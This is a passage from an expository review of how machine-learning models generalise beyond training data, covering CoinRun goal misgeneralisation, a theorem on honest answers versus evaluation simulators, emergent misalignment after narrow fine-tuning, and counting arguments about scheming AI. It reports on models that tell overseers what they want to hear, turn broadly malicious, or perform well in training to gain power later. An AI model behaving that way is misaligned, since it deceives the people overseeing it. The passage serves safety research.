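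Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, find a similar pattern in methods that start from CLIP and continue training on several domains. Before that training, they measured how closely CLIP's embedding of each test image matched its embedding of the correct label. Accuracy after training was close to zero for some of the worst-matched images and close to perfect for the best-matched ones. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image predicted accuracy much less well.

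They then split five DomainBed datasets by this score. Recent methods do very well on the well-matched images, sometimes better than a model trained on the test domain itself. Every method has low accuracy on the poorly matched images, and recent methods do no better than older ones. Some of this is due to the split, which selects images that CLIP already handled poorly. But if the further training had produced general new features, it should have helped more with those images.

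### Inside and beyond the mixture

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, turn this pattern into a general objection. They count data as out-of-distribution only if they lie outside the convex hull of the training domains, which is the set of distributions one can make by mixing those domains in any proportions. For a mixture with shares $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, the risk is

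$$R_{\sum_i \alpha_i P_i}(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i R_{P_i}(h),$$

so it can't exceed the risk on the worst training domain. A classifier with at most 3% error by day and by night has at most 3% error on any mix of the two. Fog is not a mix of day and night, so the formula does not limit the error there.

They trained networks to tell birds from cats using upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees, then tested them at angles from 30 to 150 degrees. More training data steadily reduced the error for small rotations, but for large ones the error stayed high and sometimes rose. Blurred images gave the same pattern. When the networks were trained on paintings and sketches, error on cartoons fell quickly as the training set grew, but for other combinations of styles it barely fell.

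The boundary in these experiments is less sharp than the definition suggests. A mixture of upright images and images at 60 degrees contains no image at 30 degrees, so test images at 30 degrees are strictly outside the hull, yet more training data improved performance on them. Training error does not constrain predictions at 30 degrees, so the network's inductive bias must explain how it generalised to the angle in between. In another test, on two datasets of the same ten object categories from different sources, training on either dataset steadily reduced error on the other.

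These networks were also small and trained from scratch on small images, so they are weak evidence about models trained on much of the web. Zhang and colleagues interpret pretraining and augmentation as ways of enlarging the hull. This interpretation is consistent with the results on drawings, and it implies that the problem remains for data outside the enlarged hull.

### Success on novel tasks

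The AI systems of 2026 do well on tasks that look far outside any mixture of training data. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize verified the result, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). That run used a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

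This is strong evidence that learned systems can do more than repeat what they have seen. It also supports the claim that worst cases are a poor guide to how capable systems will handle new problems in practice.

It is much weaker evidence that low training error is enough, because developers did not train these systems by ERM on one i.i.d. sample. They first train them to predict text from a very wide range of sources. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, so the model's own actions affect which examples it learns from next. Developers also choose the tasks, often with new kinds of problem in mind, and nobody outside the company can check how closely those tasks resemble the test environments.

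The test also provides information that the tie argument assumes is unavailable. Suppose two hypotheses fit everything in training, but one predicts that a certain key moves a block left and the other predicts that it moves the block right. A classifier has to commit to one. A system in an ARC-AGI-3 environment can press the key and look, which gives it data from the new distribution before its final answer. The habit of experimenting and the ability to learn from the result still have to carry over from training. Experimenting helps less when the first mistake does serious harm, or when nothing in the new situation reveals that the answer was wrong.

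## The view that behaviour in training cannot settle what a capable system has learned

A system that handles an unfamiliar situation skilfully may still use that skill for something its developers never intended. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching a goal that always appears alongside some other feature. An agent that pursues the goal and one that pursues the feature take the same actions in training and earn the same reward. So the reward can't determine which of them training produces, just as training error can't distinguish between two classifiers that agree on every training photograph.

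Some AI safety researchers conclude that developers of capable systems need evidence beyond a system's behaviour, such as evidence about its internal workings. The case for this draws on experiments with small game-playing agents and on a theorem about honesty.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The best-known experiments are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, which covered 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The experimenters then put the coin in random reachable places.

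The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent continues to act capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that only heads right will often hit the coin by accident, so its raw success rate can look good. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a rerun of the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent could have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

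When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. If a policy that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time in those levels, it loses less than 1% of its total training reward. That small difference in reward was enough to change which policy the agent learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the trained agent reached coins anywhere in the level. No training level had a coin in the middle, so the reward did not rule out a policy that seeks coins near the right-hand end and ignores all others. Once the data had excluded "always move right", the learner's inductive bias favoured the intended policy.

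Adding a little variation to the training environment does not always stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a growing region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer perfectly predicted the reward during training.

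In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This choice is consistent with the training reward, since the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line. If the developers wanted lines, they would need either different training data or a learner biased towards shape.

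One trained system can contain two different substitutes for the same goal. The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward to guide the policy's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the policy had also learned to go to the wall, the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and continued right. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to move right, but neither tracked the coin.

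In these experiments, "goal" describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues judge whether a sequence of moves is goal-directed by comparing its probability for agents that pursue some reward, averaged over possible rewards, with its probability for arbitrary policies. On a small grid, this test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to both a path to the goal's old location and a path to its new one, but only about 7% to a memorised route that failed from a new starting point. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is the agent's visible behaviour.

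### Honest answers and answers that an evaluator accepts

Moving a few coins worked because the experimenters could still reward the agent for reaching them. Developers of a very capable system may not be able to tell which of its answers are right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether developers can train such a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers cannot observe.

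One of their examples is a system that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training snippets, and every label is right because the snippets are easy to check. People then use the system on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest system reports its own best judgement of that code, whereas an evaluation simulator predicts what the engineer would say about it.

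| Code snippet | Occurs in training | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a subtle bug | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The third row assumes that the system itself can spot the subtle bug.

Friedl and colleagues describe the environment as a graph of variables with arrows for causal influence. One variable is the system's answer. A change of distribution, $\sigma$, is an intervention on some of the other variables, and the developers can train only on a limited set $\mathcal{S}$ of distributions. A system is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it acts optimally under each of them. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if, given the system's observations $o$ and its own model of the world $\mathcal{M}^A$,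 no other value is more probable:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y}\mid o)\quad\text{for every } \hat{y}.$$

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee repeats a linesman's mistaken call. But Friedl and colleagues, building on Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents, show that under certain conditions, honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

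A general lemma explains why this can fail. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ a rival objective.

1. Suppose that under every distribution in $\mathcal{S}$, the same policies are optimal for $U$ and for $\tilde{U}$. Suppose also that under some distribution $\tilde{\sigma}$ outside $\mathcal{S}$, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ scores very badly on $U$.
2. Consider an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ under every distribution.
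3. Its policies on $\mathcal{S}$ are also optimal for $U$, so it is robustly capable there by the developers' own standard.
4. A training strategy that may return any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ may return this one. Under $\tilde{\sigma}$ it remains skilled at pursuing $\tilde{U}$ and scores very badly on $U$.

For honesty, let $U$ reward the answer that is most probably true and $\tilde{U}$ reward agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on $\mathcal{S}$ but makes some under another distribution, the two objectives coincide throughout training but differ under the other distribution. By the theorem, a training strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even though all the feedback was correct.

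A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of snippets, the correct label is still the best prediction of each verdict, and honesty can still earn the highest reward. But if the engineer always passes snippets with one kind of bug, a system that learns this pattern earns more reward by passing them too. In that case, under the theorem's conditions, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This resembles the skin-lesion example with surgical ink, where the wrong predictor had strictly lower training error.

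Together, the two theorems imply that the remedy from CoinRun does not work here. In CoinRun, a level with the coin in the middle rewards coin-seeking over moving right. But when the reward is the engineer's verdict, training rewards the simulator on any snippet where the honest answer differs from the predictable verdict. Adding harder snippets therefore either leaves the tie in place or breaks it in favour of the simulator.

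### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty, but this is broader than what the theorem shows. A training method could receive only behavioural feedback and still reliably favour honest systems because of its inductive bias, in which case it would not be indifferent.

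Friedl and colleagues partly close this gap by defining indifference in terms of the developers' knowledge. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either. With this definition, the theorem implies that developers who know only that the system performs optimally in training cannot be certain that it is honest. A proof that the training method favours honesty would remove the indifference, but the feedback alone cannot provide one.

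The other assumptions mostly make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The developers and the system share the same set of variables, so every question refers to something in the system's model of the world. Each question concerns the value of only one variable. If a system divided up the world very differently from people, it might be unclear what an honest answer to some questions would be. The theorem also does not establish how often the honest and simulated answers differ in use. If subtle bugs are rare, the simulator may seldom give a wrong answer, though those few errors could matter most.

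Better tools can let an evaluator observe what was previously hidden. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, for example, before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in 1846. If the evaluator never errs on the questions people ask, a system that simulates the evaluator will answer them as well as an honest one. But the most capable systems are useful partly because they can answer questions that people can't check.

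Developers could also use interpretability, which studies a network's internal workings, to base feedback on what a system represents as true, or they could design the system to be honest from the start. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on interpretability-based feedback and on how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones, but offer no solution. Evidence from inside a network would need validation too, because a measurement that tracks the system's beliefs in training might track the evaluator's instead.

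### Emergent misalignment

In a recent case involving large language models, a learner's bias determined whether it learned a narrow solution or a general one. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

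The training examples are consistent with both "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously in general". They contain no questions about dictators, so they do not directly penalise either solution for how it answers them. Something in the model or the training procedure led to the general solution.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car advice and asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned, so the effect is not simply the loss of safety training. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer.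 Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, and that amplifying a malicious one lowers the training loss by making the narrow bad examples more probable, but also affects answers on other subjects.

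This is a preference for what is simple in terms of the concepts the model already represents. To a person, "give bad car advice" is a smaller change than "become a villain", but a model that already represents villains may make the larger change more easily. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced features of this kind in four open-weight models to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

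Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning by comparing a 14-billion-parameter model's internal activity on identical responses when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as careful. Removing the resulting directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. However, removing the resulting directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour training was supposed to teach. This shows that both depended on the same directions in this model, but the method did not produce a model that learned only the narrow behaviour.

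*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules on one combination of model and subject, and found none that gave better broad alignment with similar or lower training loss. This suggests that, in practice, the general solution may fit even the narrow data better than the narrow solution does. If so, the case is closer to the surgical ink example than to an exact tie between the two solutions.

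The proportion of bad examples also matters. With 6,000 training examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 75% of the code was insecure, but for health advice 25% bad examples were enough. Correct examples raise the training loss of a generally malicious persona because it fits them badly. After a model had been trained on insecure code, 35 further steps on four correct examples each reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% when those examples were secure code and 0.5% when they were health advice. In this case, at least, the bias that spread bad behaviour across subjects also spread good behaviour.

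In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They measured how far each test prompt lies from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal space. The farther a prompt was from the centre, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of $-0.73$ across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to adopt an evil persona produced no such pattern. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

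These results are evidence against a complete switch of character that affects all prompts equally. They fit better with the weaker claim that fine-tuning strengthens features which some prompts activate more than others. Either way, the original model's representations help determine how far the training generalises. Developers can compute the distance measure before fine-tuning, which is a practical advantage, but it predicts scores from an AI judge whose ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.6.

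### Counting arguments

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not that it is likely to. An engineer could accept the proof and still expect ordinary training to produce honest systems almost every time. Estimating the probability requires a view of which solutions training favours, and one common approach is to count the possible solutions.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would help it get into a position to pursue that goal, whereas other systems need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward, which is supposed to make schemers more likely, other things being equal.

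Carlsmith gives a subjective probability of about 25% that training would produce this behaviour. The estimate assumes that developers use standard methods and diverse, long-horizon tasks to train a model that is coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat above human level. In *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)*, Carlsmith says that much of the case for expecting schemers rests on counting arguments of this kind.

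Belrose and Pope (2024) reply, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

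Almost all of these functions fail on new sums, yet trained networks generalise. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data while performing at chance on new data. These networks were close to the ones that ordinary training produces, so ordinary training could reach them, but it does not produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

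Their objection defeats any argument that gives every function equal weight. Ebtekar and colleagues showed that no learner generalises from that starting point. The choice of what to count also matters, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is $1/3$, $1/2$ or $1/4$, depending on whether the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre, or its midpoint is chosen uniformly at random. Counting a system's possible goals can likewise give a different answer from counting its possible network weights.

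Defenders of counting arguments answer that they never meant equal weights. One reply posted under Belrose and Pope's essay treats counting and simplicity as two ways of describing the same prior, because a simple specification leaves many details free and so covers many cases. The probability of a schemer is then the total weight of schemers divided by the total weight of all systems that do well in training. The weights can change this probability greatly even when the number of possible schemers stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 possible schemers and one honest system. If each schemer has a millionth of the honest system's weight, the probability of a schemer is about 0.1%. If each has a thousandth, it is 50%.

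The addition example provides less information about those weights than it seems to. Its new sums come from the same distribution as the training sums, so further examples would expose a network that had only memorised the first 992. More training data of the same kind would not expose a schemer that behaves well throughout training. Success at addition shows that networks have a useful bias, but it doesn't show which of two solutions that bias favours when both perform equally well throughout training.

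CoinRun is better evidence on that point, and another commenter uses it to argue against simply counting the policies that fit the training data. Astronomically many policies could seek the coin in training levels where its position was randomised and do something bizarre elsewhere, but the agent learned to seek the coin in general. The same kind of learner had learned to move right when the coin never moved in training. Its bias therefore ruled out the bizarre policies in both cases, but did not always lead to the intended one.

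CoinRun also provides only limited evidence about schemers, because its agents cannot recognise that they are in training and adjust their behaviour accordingly. A system that could do so might pass every varied test for the sake of some later goal, and more varied training would then not remove that goal. Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased against such systems, because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer under test. This is the right kind of argument, since it concerns the weights. However, it depends on which inputs a network represents as similar, and a difference between a test and real use that is subtle to people could be large in a capable model's internal representation.

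Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network contains a goal separate from its behaviour. In their view, goals are descriptions that people apply to patterns of behaviour, and training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. This view weakens arguments in which training fills an empty "goal slot" at random. It does not address the subtle bug, because the honest system and the evaluation simulator give different answers to the same question, however people describe their goals.

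*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a middle position, arguing that counting possibilities provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further those possibilities are from how developers actually train systems. In a biological analogy, most of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution produced legs easily. Nobody yet knows whether training selects for honest systems as readily as evolution selected for legs.

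## How far equally accurate models diverge, and whether familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

Engineers can measure how strongly a learner's bias favours one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. They train the same network many times on the same examples, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trained networks will behave alike on familiar data, but the weaker the bias, the more they will differ on unfamiliar data.

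A second test compares many models to see whether those with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data. If they nearly always do, ordinary training is a good policy in practice, even if the tie argument allows exceptions.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues ran experiments of the first kind on images, language and medical data, building on earlier work with language models. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. They tested all the copies on corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

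| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy on pixelated images is more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images. ImageNet accuracy did not usefully predict which copies would do better on corrupted images, since the 95% interval for the correlation included zero on every corruption test.

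Copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet but gave different answers. Two copies disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16.0% of ImageNet images and 24.5% of the ImageNet images whose classes also appear in ObjectNet. The increase is less striking given the higher error rate on ObjectNet, because networks that are usually wrong have many ways to disagree. The error rate was 24% on ImageNet and 74% on ObjectNet, so disagreement was about two-thirds of the error rate on both.

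A permutation test is better evidence, because it estimates how much the copies' accuracies would vary if errors fell on them at random. The variation on ImageNet was consistent with chance (p = 0.20), but the variation on ObjectNet was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002). Some copies were therefore more accurate on ObjectNet, though only by a fraction of a percentage point.

BiT offers some support for training on broad data. It was more accurate on every test, and its copies disagreed on only 25.3% of ObjectNet images. But on altered contrast and on ObjectNet, accuracy varied more than twice as much among its copies as among those of the less accurate model. Part of this difference is a floor effect, since a network with 9% accuracy has little room to vary, but the random seed still affected BiT's accuracy after training on 300 million images.

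On familiar data, the differences between copies are mostly luck with the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best copy beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, which implies that true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

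Someone who keeps retraining a model like this to get a better test score is therefore wasting computing time. However, Jordan reports that the retrained copies' true accuracies vary a lot when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Familiar data can fix a model's accuracy on the training distribution to within a few hundredths of a point while only loosely constraining its behaviour on other distributions.

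### Genetic scores and retinal images

Equally accurate models can also diverge when they aren't neural networks. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Many variants are near-duplicates because people usually inherit them together. Analysts therefore group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye by keeping different variants from the same clusters. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Their performance varied far more on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

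Suppose one genetic variant affects eye pressure and another merely tends to accompany it. A score can use either variant with similar accuracy in a population where the two nearly always occur together, but only the first keeps working in a population where they often occur separately. Counting features does not help to choose between scores, since every score uses one variant per cluster. Data from a population where the variants often occur separately would help, as advocates of varied data would expect. The standard rule for choosing variants had a slight advantage among British participants and none among the others.

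D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra spread was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that allowed for sample size still found a difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities of disease on all four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth, so a clinic that had checked them only on the first four would have had no reason to prefer either.

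A similar experiment on skin conditions was less conclusive. Of four skin types tested separately, only one showed more variation between copies than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The largest divergence came from one of the earlier experiments on language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples.

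On familiar sentence pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies labelled 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and another 526 incorrectly.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to make a shortcut fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will answer that it does if it treats a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. On pairs that swap subject and object like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would score 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, and nearly all the variation came from the sixth, which contains these swaps.

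McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can lead a learner with a weak bias to many different solutions, none favoured over the others, and that a stronger bias may be needed to reduce the variation. This partly fits the case for simplicity, since the solution does depend on the learner's bias, but on these sentences BERT's bias is too weak to produce the same solution consistently.

D'Amour and colleagues later replicated and extended this result by pretraining five BERT models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuning each 20 times. Familiar accuracy again stayed within about a point. The rank correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the test for shortcuts was 0.07, so familiar accuracy would have been nearly useless for picking the model that did best on that test. The correlation was about 0.4 for a test that added spelling errors. Perhaps familiar accuracy is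 more informative when a shift only makes the text messier than when it removes a shortcut.

The pretraining seed also affected how the models used gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues used a sentence-similarity task to test, for many occupations, whether a model treated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, so a model could score well without strong stereotypes.

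The weights of the BERT copies contain information that familiar accuracy does not. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that the copies which handle word order and the copies which rely on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss. Within a basin, one copy's weights can be moved to another's without the loss rising much, but between basins the loss rises along the way. This is encouraging for those who want evidence from inside a model, but the basins only sort the copies into groups, and we still need to test the copies on unfamiliar sentences to learn which group has the better rule.

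BERT is small by 2026 standards. Few research groups can afford to pretrain a frontier language model even five times, so experiments of this kind are rare at that scale. Recent evidence on large models mostly concerns fine-tuning, and some of it suggests a strong bias shared across models more than random variation between seeds. Emergent misalignment, for instance, appeared in GPT-4o and in several open-weight models. If copies of a large model trained from different seeds agree more than copies of BERT do, they would be more predictable, but they could all have learned the same wrong rule.

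### Accuracy on the line

These experiments compare models with almost identical accuracy, whereas Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared models of very different accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. Both axes used a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For many distribution shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

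The line relating familiar to unfamiliar accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2. It accounted for 98.4% among 162 satellite-image models tested on later years and scored on the worst region. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of i.i.d. training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, note that researchers have often taken this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious features are uncommon in practice. A model that gained familiar accuracy from a shortcut that fails elsewhere should drop below the line, and few models did. On this reading, the practical advice would be to raise familiar accuracy by any available means and expect accuracy on new data to rise with it. Miller and colleagues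 are more cautious, and say it is unclear whether this is the only or even the best way to improve accuracy on new data.

The lines are consistent with the experiments with seeds. A line that accounts for 99.6% of the variation still misses a typical model by about 6% of the total spread on the probit scale. That is accurate enough to rank a model with 90% familiar accuracy above one with 70%. But two copies of ResNet-50 that differ by a tenth of a percentage point in familiar accuracy sit at practically the same place on the line, so it can barely predict which will do better on unfamiliar data.

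Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines appear. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and the $d$ measurements of an input average $\mu$ times the label, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. In the new distribution, the average becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

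$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation. The first term is a straight line. The second depends on how far the shift points along the classifier's own weights, and in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one.

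With $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and 100,000 measurements, a classifier with 95% familiar accuracy has 87.5% accuracy on the new distribution if we ignore the second term. That term typically changes the result by a few hundredths of a percentage point, but if $\Delta$ points directly against the classifier's weights, it lowers the accuracy to 74%.

The line therefore holds only if the shift is unrelated to the features the classifier relies on. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models could break it. A spurious feature can also break it without an adversary. For example, if a skin-lesion network has learned to rely on surgical ink, a shift to photographs without ink removes the feature it uses.

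Accuracy on familiar data sometimes predicts accuracy on new data poorly. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models detect tumours in patches of tissue and are tested on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but starting from ImageNet weights did not tighten the correlation. The linear fit between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was also poor when random noise was added to images ($R^2 = 0.44$), but $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images.

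### Whether the benchmarks contain the harmful shifts

Perhaps the lines are so common because the usual test sets don't remove the shortcuts, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the spurious relation must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

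Suppose a label is $+1$ or $-1$, and that in training, shape and background each equal the label plus independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One classifier uses only shape, and another uses the sum of the two features. In the new data, shape is unchanged, but the background averages a different multiple of the label.

| Background in the new data | Accuracy using shape alone | Accuracy using both |
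|---|---|---|
| 1 times the label (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 times the label | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 (uninformative) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| $-1$ times the label (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

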